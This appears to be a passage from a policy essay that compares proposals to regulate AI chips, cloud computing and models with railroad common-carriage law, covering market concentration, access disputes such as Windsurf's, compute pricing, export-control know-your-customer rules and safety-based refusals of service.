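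Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest legal argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI can be regulated even though models improve quickly, because the supply chain from chips through cloud computing to models and applications has been fairly stable, and so have the ways a supplier at one stage can mistreat customers at the next. Waiting would give the largest companies time to entrench themselves. They also prefer rules made in advance to antitrust suits, which usually come after the damage is done.

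| Tool | What the supplier would have to do | Where supporters would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Serve all comers and treat similar customers alike | Chips while they are scarce, cloud, models |
| Published prices | Post uniform prices and follow them | Mainly cloud |
| Structural separation | Sell off businesses that compete with its customers | Between cloud and the layers above it |
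| Interoperability | Let customers move or combine services easily | Cloud, models |
| Price control | Charge what a regulator sets or allows | Not in the detailed plans for AI |

Narechania and Sitaraman describe government price-setting as part of utility law, but for AI they ask for equal access and published prices instead. The last row matters because critics often argue as if price-setting were the whole proposal. Equal access and published prices could still lead to price-setting, as they did for railroads, because a supplier can overcharge everybody at a uniform price.

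Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, turns the cloud proposals into draft legislation. Under the draft, cloud companies could not discriminate in access, price or quality between similar customers who wanted a lawful and reasonable service. It would also ban committed-spend discounts (private price cuts for customers that promise to spend a certain amount), free credits for new customers, fees for moving data out, and priority access to limited supply for preferred customers. Companies would have to disclose how they set prices and how they decide whom to serve first.

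Ramzanali would also make Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, give up their cloud businesses. A cloud company could rent out computers and the basic software for using them, but could not own AI models or applications that run on them, or share directors or staff with its former parent. Supporters like this rule because it is easy to enforce. An official can see whether a cloud company owns a model developer, much as a railroad inspector could see whether a car had an automatic coupler, but would find it far harder to detect slightly slower service for a competitor.

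The draft exempts companies that use their own data centres and do not rent them out, such as Meta. This keeps the law manageable, but it leaves a gap like the exception in the commodities clause for a railroad's own use. An AI developer rich enough to build its own data centres could stay integrated, but it would lose the exemption if it rented spare capacity to startups. Some companies might therefore rent out less.

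Interoperability, by contrast, makes it easier for customers to leave a provider. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let people keep their phone numbers when they changed companies, and Ramzanali wants cloud customers to be able to move their data in the same way. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common software interface for models, so that an application built on one company's model could switch to another's without much rewriting. They would also consider a public cloud that competed with private ones.

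Someone would have to administer these regulations. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) urge Congress to establish a new expert agency. They think that stretching laws written for other industries to cover AI is like patching bad software, where each patch is harder to make than the last.

### How concentrated the supply is

The clearest market-share figures are for cloud computing. Ramzanali gives Amazon 31 per cent of worldwide cloud revenue, Microsoft 24 per cent and Alphabet 11 per cent, or 66 per cent in all. He dates the shares to the last quarter of 2024, but the market-research release he cites came out in February 2024, so they probably describe the end of 2023. His later essay, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in winter 2026, puts the three companies' shares at 29, 20 and 13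 per cent, or 62 per cent in all.

The first set of figures covers rented computing and the basic software for using it, whether or not the customer is working on AI. It excludes finished programs sold over the internet, a market Ramzanali describes as less concentrated. The same three companies also run about 60% of the world's AI data centres.

The cloud companies' 62 per cent share is well above the 35 per cent that Ramzanali reports for the top three American banks, but slightly below the 63 per cent for the top three airlines and the 68 per cent for the top three fixed broadband companies. The government stopped setting air fares decades ago, so a share of this size does not by itself justify price control. Unlike airlines, however, the cloud companies also compete with many of their customers.

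*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent, Google 21 per cent and Meta 8 per cent. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The size of the market is also unclear, as the paper puts it at $37 billion in 2025, but a footnote to the same passage gives $8.4 billion for early that year.

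Chips may be the most concentrated layer. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that ChatGPT ran on processors designed by one company, Nvidia, and manufactured by another, TSMC. Nvidia has some competition in design from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips. But those companies are also the three big cloud providers, so their chips reduce their own dependence on Nvidia more than they reduce anyone else's dependence on the three of them.

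### Favouritism in practice

The closest parallel to the railroads' treatment of oil shippers is how cloud companies allocate scarce chips. Ramzanali cites a 2025 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report, which found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority in order to serve a major AI developer that was its partner. The startup had the same complaint as the shipper who was offered a fair rate but no oil cars. The FTC also found that cloud companies gave better prices to business partners, especially AI developers in which they had invested. A big customer might get priority and lower prices for its size alone, so these favours don't all prove a conflict of interest.

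Cloud companies have also used one business to win customers for another. Amazon reportedly agreed to carry HBO Max on its Fire TV devices only if the streaming service's owner, WarnerMedia, extended its cloud contract. The cloud companies have also favoured AI developers they have a stake in when choosing which ready-to-use models to offer. In August 2025 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5, while Amazon and Google offered Anthropic's Claude but not GPT-5. This favouritism is milder, because customers could still, with more effort, run almost any model on any cloud.

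The best-documented dispute between AI companies involves Windsurf, a startup whose software helps people write code. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. In early May, news outlets reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later Anthropic, which supplied Windsurf's default model, told Windsurf it would cut off the startup's direct access to some Claude models within five days.

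An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told a conference more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding product, Claude Code, which may have been another motive.

Some frustrated users left Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase never closed, Google hired the startup's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and a competitor, Cognition, bought what remained. Windsurf later offered more than twenty models, with one based on Claude as the default. Claude's return after the OpenAI deal failed fits Kaplan's explanation best, though Anthropic may also have had more capacity by then. In January 2026, Anthropic reportedly stopped a rival developer, xAI, from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool.

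Ramzanali and Rajan want a law against "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among "similarly situated" users of a model, and they say it would have protected Windsurf. It might not have, because Anthropic could argue that a startup about to join its main competitor is not in the same situation as other customers. The railroads won a similar argument about "substantially similar circumstances" in the Alabama Midland case. A law meant to cover Windsurf should explicitly bar providers from cutting off a customer because of its ties to a competitor.

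An outright refusal to serve a customer is easy to detect, but *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that model suppliers will often discriminate by means other than the posted price. They can vary how many requests a customer may send, how much text the model accepts at once, or which features it includes. For this reason, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would have regulation cover speed and quality of service as well as price. The regulator would need records of how each customer's requests were handled and staff able to interpret them.

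### Whether competition is strong enough already

The market for models offers the best evidence against regulation. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, by which time Anthropic had overtaken it. No railroad with the only line into a town lost the town's business to a competitor in two years. If a better model can displace the leader that quickly, the leader has good reason to keep its customers happy.

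Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for the few months before the next one arrives. Windsurf's case shows that harm can happen quickly. But Windsurf was hurt because the cut-off was sudden and its users strongly preferred Claude, not because Anthropic had a monopoly. Windsurf could and did offer other models. Its case therefore supports a rule against abrupt or discriminatory refusals better than it supports treating the leading model as a monopoly.

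Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run, provide another check. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research that closed models account for about 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue, so they earn about six times as much per unit of use. Customers may pay the difference because closed models suit them better or because switching is difficult. The paper attributes it to lock-in. Windsurf's long menu of models suggests that some developers can switch easily, but a bank that has tested and approved one model may find it harder.

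Open-weight models do nothing about concentration in chips and cloud computing, because even a free model needs computers to run on. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that cloud companies can profit from open software at its makers' expense. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, competing with the company that made it.

Competition in cloud computing looks weaker. Ramzanali accepts that the cost of compute has fallen, but cites a 2023 study by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found profits well above what it would expect in a competitive market. Costs can fall while profits stay too high, just as average railroad rates fell for decades while captive shippers still paid too much. New suppliers have appeared, including CoreWeave, which specialises in AI. In May 2025 it was worth about $48 billion, roughly a fortieth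 of the value of one of the cloud giants. Its customers included Microsoft and Alphabet, so part of the new capacity went to its larger competitors.

Scarcity also weakens competition, because when every chip is in use, a badly treated customer can't switch suppliers, even if there are ten. The FTC's case about chips and Anthropic's remark about capacity both suggest that shortages have given suppliers this power over customers. Suppliers could lose it quickly if companies build too many data centres, and the compute market would then look more like the railroad market during its rate wars.

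### The price of an hour on one chip

The illustration below uses invented figures to show how a regulator might set the price of compute. An accelerator, a chip specialised for AI, costs $40,000 and runs 70 per cent of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. The regulator spreads the cost evenly over the chip's useful life, a method called straight-line depreciation.

| Assumed useful life | Hours of use | Capital cost per hour |
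|---|---|---|
| Six years | 36,792 | $1.09 |
| Three years | 18,396 | $2.17 |

This part of the price can double depending on how long the regulator guesses the chip will last. If the chip and its cooling use 12 cents of power an hour and investors receive 10 per cent on the $40,000 in the first year, electricity and profit add about 77 cents an hour under either assumption, so the gap of more than a dollar remains.

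If the regulator misjudges how long a chip will stay useful, either the owner or its customers lose money. Suppose a chip costs $40,000. If the regulator assumes six years and the chip is obsolete after three, the owner never recovers $20,000. If the regulator assumes three years and leaves the price unchanged while the chip works for six, customers pay $80,000 toward it. The owner knows far more than the regulator about when it will replace its chips, and it gains from giving a short estimate.

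The cost also depends on demand. If the chip is busy only half the time, the six-year cost rises from $1.09 to $1.52 an hour. The regulator could not avoid these guesses by using the chip's resale value, because that value depends on what the chip can earn, and therefore on the price the regulator is setting. The fair-value test for railroads had the same circularity.

Suppose that after two years a new chip does twice the work for the same $40,000. A competitor using it can provide the equivalent of an hour on the old chip at a capital cost of 54 cents. The regulated company, still charging $1.09, loses its customers unless the regulator either lets it cut its price and accept a loss or makes the competitor charge more. The Interstate Commerce Commission often kept prices from falling.

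These problems were milder for railroads, because track lasts for decades and a ton of wheat needs much the same service every year. Models are harder to price than chip-hours, which are at least measurable. Companies usually charge for models by the amount of text processed, but the same amount from a better model is a different product, and a supplier could meet a price limit by making its answers slower or shorter. Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection that AI changes too fast for equal-access rules by pointing to its stable supply chain, but that stability does not help a regulator set a price for the latest model.

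### Rules that protect the wrong companies

Wilson (2019), in *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*, draws the opposite lesson from railroad history. Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, was speaking about large technology companies before the AI boom. She argued that duties that sound simple become complicated in practice, as Congress's repeated additions to the 1887 Act showed, and that regulators end up protecting companies from competition at their customers' expense.

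One of her examples is the dispute over the Southern Railway's grain cars, in which the commission reduced the proposed rate cut from 60 to 53.5 per cent to protect barges. Another is the *Ingot Molds* case of 1965. Two railroads had lowered a rate from Pittsburgh to a factory in Kentucky to match the combined barge and truck rate, but the commission struck it down as too low. The Supreme Court upheld the decision and praised the commission for avoiding a rate war.

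She found the same habit at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines from 1938. The board rarely allowed a price cut, so airlines competed by offering carved steak and piano lounges, while many planes flew less than 60 per cent full. It also rejected one airline's request to put sleeper seats in first class.

Wilson credits the end of this system with large savings. Adjusted for inflation, airlines' revenue per passenger mile fell from 33.3 cents in 1974 to 13 cents in 2010. A 1990 study that she also cites estimated that fares were only 18 per cent lower than they would have been under regulation. That is still a substantial saving, but much of the longer decline probably had other causes.

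Her best examples all involve a regulator that kept prices up or competitors out. None of the detailed AI proposals would let a regulator set minimum prices. An agency that could only stop a cloud company from favouring its partners could not have decided *Ingot Molds* as the commission did.

Her warning applies much better to Ramzanali's proposed ban on free credits and committed-spend discounts, which he supports partly because smaller cloud companies cannot match them. Startups that now get free compute would have to pay for it, partly to help their suppliers' competitors, in roughly the way that grain shippers' bills ended up supporting barges.

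Uniform public prices could also weaken competition among the big three cloud companies, for the same reason that railroads trying to keep their pools together welcomed a ban on secret rebates. Suppose a cloud company rents out a million chip-hours a month at $3 each and spends $1 on running each one. It could privately offer $2.50 to win a customer who needs 100,000 hours, and earn another $150,000. If it must offer everyone the same price, the cut costs it $500,000 on its existing business, so it leaves the price at $3. The other two can see its price list and keep their own prices at $3 too.

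Supporters can reply that private discounts go to customers with bargaining power while small customers pay full price, a complaint Wicker's Iowa grain dealers would have shared. But a rule can address that without banning every discount. Ramzanali and Rajan would let model companies sell different levels of service at different prices, provided the offers are open to the market. Cloud companies could be allowed to do the same, including by offering volume discounts to all customers of the same size.

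Other critics fear that AI companies will use regulation to secure their position. Crews (2026) argues in *Welcome to the Machine* that subsidies, public-private partnerships and standards boards tend to elevate a few dominant companies and invite capture. His target is an industrial policy that OpenAI proposed. The objection is weaker against a rule that makes dominant companies serve their competitors, because those companies would gain little from the rule. It still applies fully to the agency that enforces the rule. Sitaraman complains that people call the whole field captured merely because businesses can benefit from it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture supports him, but it does not show that a new agency would resist pressure.

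### Investment under a price cap

Price control may also discourage companies from building the capacity that would end a shortage. Suppose an investor considering the $40,000 accelerator sees an even chance that it will earn $2.40 an hour after running costs or only 60 cents. The average is $1.50, comfortably above the capital cost of $1.09 an hour over six years. A regulator could cap earnings at $1.30, which is still above the capital cost, but this would limit the gain from the good outcome without reducing the risk of the bad one. The average would fall to 95 cents, and the investor would not buy.

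Narechania and Sitaraman note that regulators who set rates have also tried to ensure a reasonable return on investment. A regulator could do this by letting prices rise when demand is weak, but customers with other suppliers would leave. Utilities can promise investors a steady return mainly because their customers are captive. Railroad regulation gives investors little reason to expect such a return. The commission refused higher rates after 1910 while costs were rising, and it later did not guarantee railroads a return when they lost traffic to trucks.

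The case for a cap is even weaker for models. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year when Ramzanali and Rajan wrote, so there was no obvious monopoly profit to remove.

Equal-access rules put less at risk, because a company may still charge high prices when compute is scarce. Separation is harder to judge. Ramzanali argues that the cloud businesses might be worth more on their own, since some customers avoid buying from a competitor and some investors want shares in a company that only sells cloud services. But he also describes the parent companies' "deep pockets" and the steady business they give their clouds. Wilson thinks that integration usually makes companies more efficient. A forced sale would give up any such efficiency and would be hard to reverse.

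### Equal access and price control at each layer

Electricity, which all the other layers depend on, already has both. State regulators set what many utilities may charge, and they have begun to write special terms for data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Without such a rule, other customers might have to pay for power lines built for a data centre that used less electricity than planned. Price control is workable for electricity because a kilowatt-hour does not improve from year to year, the lines last for decades, and most customers cannot choose another grid.

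Chips have none of these advantages. They change every year or two, and buyers can resell them, so a low official price would mostly enrich the first buyers in line. Requiring equal treatment during a shortage is a better idea but hard to carry out. If a manufacturer can fill only two-thirds of its orders and must cut everyone by the same proportion, customers will order 50% more than they need. A rule would have to make them pay for what they reserve, as Ohio does with electricity. It should also end when the shortage does, as Narechania and Sitaraman suggest.

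The case for equal-access rules is strongest in cloud computing. The same three companies have led the market for years, they compete with their own customers, and the FTC found at least one startup losing its place in the queue to a partner. Regulators could require the three companies to publish how they allocate scarce chips, offer the same terms to similar customers, and let customers move their data out without a penalty. These rules would be useful even if the companies competed strongly on price. Structural separation would do more, but at a higher cost, and makes sense mainly if a regulator finds it cannot detect favouritism. Price controls are unsuitable while chips lose value so quickly and new suppliers are still entering the market. They would become more reasonable if entry stopped and the three companies kept earning unusually high profits on equipment that no longer changed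 much.

The rule for models should be narrower. A supplier should not be able to cut off or slow down a paying customer merely because the customer or its owner competes with the supplier, though it could still refuse service on safety grounds. A minimum notice period would also help, since five days is very little time to move a business to another model. A regulator could not sensibly set the leading model's price, because the leading model changes too often and differs too much from the one before it.

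## The duty to serve everyone and the duty to refuse dangerous customers

Many AI safety plans depend on cloud companies refusing some customers, while supporters of common carriage want the same companies to accept everyone. A common carriage rule with no safety exception could force a cloud company to rent chips to someone designing a pathogen, but an exception would give AI suppliers an excuse to refuse competitors.

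### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating AI through the companies that supply its compute. Few companies own data centres with the tens of thousands of chips needed for the strongest models, so a government could learn about much of the most advanced work by dealing with those few.

"Governing Through the Cloud" gives compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they track who has used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of what customers say about their work. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

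Much of this needs no new technology. A provider already has billing records and basic data on how its hardware is running, which are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or using a finished one, and how much compute the work has consumed. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the provider cannot see what data the customer is training on, or whether it has run a particular safety test, unless the customer grants access to its code and data.

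Verification starts with a know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to identify and check its customers before serving them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to follow such a rule for foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to add American customers working at the same scale. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and since then know-your-customer duties have grown mainly through export controls.

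Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases. Airlines are also common carriers, so they must sell a seat to anyone who pays the fare and follows the rules, but they must turn away anyone on the government's no-fly list. An identity check that applies to every customer therefore fits easily with a duty to serve, but a conflict arises when the supplier itself decides who is dangerous.

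Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it would cover only workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But customers with workloads that large are the most likely to compete with the AI developers that cloud companies own or invest in, and a provider that verifies their work also learns about their plans.

### The chip-access rules of 2026

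In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, eased its policy on selling certain advanced chips to China but attached know-your-customer conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers to prevent blacklisted companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must also describe the buyer's checks to BIS and list intended remote users in China and several other countries.

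Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, is meant to close that gap. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides each application case by case. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence, and a centre that was already serving them has 90 days to get one.

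Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about one year to perform 10²⁵. A Chinese company without a licence can therefore still rent enough compute for a good deal of research, but not for the largest training runs.

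The rule does not itself conflict with common carriage. A cloud company that turns away an unlicensed customer is obeying a public law, and even Ramzanali's draft law covers only lawful requests. The greater worry is that providers will also refuse lawful customers. They must look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, and checking a small Singapore startup with several layers of foreign investors might cost more than the startup's business is worth. Since a provider risks penalties for serving a prohibited customer but loses only a sale by refusing a lawful one, it will tend to refuse too many. A duty to serve would give it a reason to finish the check.

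The rule exempts recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To apply the exemption, a provider has to know what its customer is running on the chips, and it will often have to rely on the customer's account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which is responsible for fair access to compute.

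### Withheld models and copied models

The government controls models much less tightly than chips. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of certain models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The government never enforced it, and BIS removed the restriction in November 2026. Developers mostly decide for themselves who may use their strongest models.

AI companies sometimes decide that nobody outside the company may use a model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, compared with 179.4 for the company's best released model.

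A common carrier's duty covers the services it offers to the public, so it would not force a developer to release a model it sells to nobody. A model offered only to chosen partners is a harder case. The developer can have a good safety reason for restricting access. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, the companies that maintain widely used software need time to fix those flaws before criminals get the same help. But the developer can easily end up favoring its best customers, or companies that do not compete with it. It could reduce that risk by publishing its conditions for access and accepting every applicant who meets them.

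Developers also try to stop customers from copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Their terms of service commonly forbid using the answers to build a competing model. They do this for safety as well as commercial reasons, because the copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

A ban on copying a model is easier to reconcile with equal access than a ban on competing with its supplier. A startup that uses a model to write code for a rival product is an ordinary customer, but one that sends the model millions of questions and trains on the answers is taking something the supplier did not mean to sell. Suppliers can't always identify copying, since a company testing a model thoroughly also sends it many similar questions. A supplier that cuts off a customer for copying should be able to point to the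 pattern of use that indicated it, and should apply the same limits to its partners.

### Explosives and chlorine

Railroads had to deal with dangerous customers long before cloud companies did. Mines and quarries needed explosives, so the railroads could not simply stop carrying them. In 1907 they set up their own Bureau of Explosives, which wrote rules for packing and handling and sent out inspectors. The next year Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to make binding regulations for carrying explosives between states. The commission relied heavily on the bureau's expertise, so much of the content of those regulations came from the industry.

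The duty to carry dangerous freight survived the deregulation of 1980. *Common Carrier Reforms to Promote a Healthy Market in the Rail Industry*, by ICLE, a think tank that wants the duty narrowed, describes Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board. An applicant wanted to run a short railroad line without carrying chlorine and similar chemicals because of insurance costs and possible liability. The board, the ICC's successor, refused to allow this. A federal appeals court agreed that railroads must carry hazardous materials if federal safety regulations permit it.

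Union Pacific raised a similar question in February 2009, when it asked the Surface Transportation Board how far its duty to serve extended (*Union Pacific Railroad Company—Petition for Declaratory Order*, 2009). US Magnesium, a Utah company, wanted to ship chlorine, which is toxic to inhale, to Louisiana and Texas. The trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through several large cities, including two that the government classed as high-threat areas (Vantuono, *STB to examine chlorine-move obligations*). Union Pacific thought the risk unnecessary and had declined to quote a price. It also said that other government agencies had asked it to find ways to reduce such shipments (Surface Transportation Board release, 2009).

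The board ruled that Union Pacific had to quote rates and carry the chlorine. Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009) reports that chemical distributors welcomed the decision.

A railroad that must carry a dangerous cargo can still try to deter the customer by charging a very high rate. In May 2009 US Magnesium complained about Union Pacific's rates for carrying chlorine to two places in Arizona. With one commissioner dissenting, the Surface Transportation Board capped them at 356 and 346 per cent of the railroad's variable cost, the part of its cost that depends on the traffic. If a shipment's variable cost was $1,000, Union Pacific could charge about $3,500. The caps allowed a large premium but kept the railroad from setting a price meant to drive the customer away. An appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2010, according to FindLaw's *Union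 Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd., No. 10-1019* (2010). Union Pacific then asked the board to rule on its special terms for toxic cargo, according to a notice by the Surface Transportation Board (2011).

Under these decisions, public rules rather than the carrier's preference determine which cargo is too dangerous to carry. A railroad that thinks the rules are too lax can ask the safety regulators to tighten them. The request that Union Pacific said it had received from other agencies did not excuse it from its duty to carry either. Under the same approach to compute, an official who wanted a cloud company to drop a customer would have to issue an order that the customer could challenge.

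ICLE's main objection is that the railroad bears the risk of carrying dangerous cargo it did not choose to accept. No insurer will fully cover a catastrophic chlorine leak, and rate limits may stop the railroad from charging enough to cover the uninsured risk. A cloud company forced to serve a risky customer could make the same complaint, and it would have a fair claim to some liability protection if it had followed the public rules.

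The railroad rule also depends on good safety regulations, which took decades to develop, and AI has far fewer of them. If Congress simply ordered cloud companies to accept every lawful request, they would have to serve dangerous customers whom no regulator had yet prohibited. The danger of a computing job can also depend on what the customer intends, which a malicious customer will hide, whereas a tank car of chlorine is equally toxic whoever owns it. A compute provider therefore needs some freedom to refuse a customer first and justify the refusal afterwards.

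### A refusal to a biology startup

Suppose a cloud company owns part of a drug-design firm. A startup that competes with the firm asks to rent 2,000 H100s for six weeks to train a model on the genomes of viruses, including some that infect people. At $3 an hour per chip, the job is worth about $6 million. The cloud company refuses, saying the model could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

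The fear is plausible. At the same 40 per cent of full speed, the job would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is far below Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ for general models, but well above its threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But the refusal also protects the cloud company's investment, and nobody outside the company can tell which reason was decisive.

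To justify the refusal, the company should first have to produce a written safety policy that it adopted before the startup applied. It would then need facts showing that the policy covers the startup. Since the company cannot normally see a customer's data, those facts would have to come from the startup's application, a failed identity check, or the startup's unwillingness to answer reasonable questions.

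The most revealing evidence would be how the cloud company treats its partner, the drug-design firm. If that firm trains on the same genomes in the same data centre, the safety argument fails unless the firm takes precautions that the startup does not. The company should also have to explain why a milder measure would not work, such as offering the chips on condition that the startup leaves out the most dangerous viruses and lets an independent expert check the data. The expert has to be independent because the cloud company should not read the research of its partner's competitor.

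The startup should receive the reasons for the refusal and enough of the evidence to contest them. The full file should go confidentially to a public agency, because publishing the exact reasons would show a malicious customer how to get around them. The agency would need expertise in biological risk and the power to order the company to provide service. No American agency currently has both for cloud computing.

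The company could refuse immediately, give the startup its reasons within two days and send the agency its file within a week. The agency could make a provisional decision two weeks later. Railroad procedure would be much too slow. Union Pacific's question about its duty took about four months to settle, and the dispute over its Arizona rates took nineteen months from the complaint to the appeals court's decision, longer than a startup with a year's money could survive.

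During those three weeks, the cloud company should keep the startup's place in the queue and pause any similar work by its own partner. A real danger would justify stopping both jobs anyway, and pausing both gives the company less reason to invent a danger to help its partner.

If the agency is still unsure at the end, it should weigh the harm each mistake could do. Several more months of delay could ruin the startup, but an engineered virus could kill a great many people, so the agency might reasonably let a doubtful refusal stand while it continues to investigate. If the startup made software for accountants instead, the agency should order service.

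### What a compute threshold misses

A rule that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to the biology startup. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state AI safety laws, use that figure to define frontier models.

Such a rule can also miss some of the strongest general models. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

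backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that "most" models might not include the very strongest ones, which is true. But a law that catches only a company's largest model still misses others that a few months earlier would have been the best in the world.

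Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the lower figure would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage.

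At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $210 million and one of 10²⁵ costs about $21 million. Most startups would still fall below the lower threshold, so Sacks's objection applies mainly to well-funded ones. It is serious for them because the cost of complying with a law does not fall tenfold when a model takes a tenth of the compute to train.

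Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by three-quarters each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years. The 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without a licence could then train it in about eight months instead of ten years.

Kaplan nonetheless thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Limits on how many chips a company can use therefore remain more useful than limits on the size of one training run. The November 2026 rule limits chips, though its threshold will still need to change as algorithms improve.

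In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) apply the same idea to everything an AI company does. Each company would log all its work in chip-hours, and auditors would check what share went to making models more capable. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent and devotes 51 per cent of its compute to serving customers. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. A limit of this kind could help customers, because a company could sell them the compute it may not use for research.

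Another option is to measure the model instead of the chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that this ignores what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of abilities (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan would combine several measures and let independent evaluators test unreleased models from inside the company.

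Cloud companies are poorly placed to run such tests because they can see who a customer is and how many chips it uses, but not what its model can do. If regulators keep relying on them and lower the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms, know-your-customer checks will cover many more ordinary companies. Cloud companies will then refuse more customers by mistake and have more chances to disguise a commercial refusal as a safety decision.

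## Railroad pools and the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption

Competitors can claim that an agreement to slow down is for safety when their motive is commercial, just as a cloud company can when it refuses a customer. In 2026 the leaders of some AI companies argued that unrestrained competition was dangerous and sought relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could coordinate on safety. Railroads had spent decades asking Congress for similar relief on the grounds that unrestrained competition was ruinous.

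### From banned pools to approved rate bureaus

The 1887 Act banned railroads from dividing traffic or revenue in fixed shares, but it did not ban agreements on rates alone. Railroads therefore formed associations that set common rates and let each line keep what it earned. In 1889 a group of western lines founded the Trans-Missouri Freight Association. A member that wanted to cut a rate had to propose the cut at a monthly meeting. If the others voted against it, the member could still go ahead after ten days' notice.

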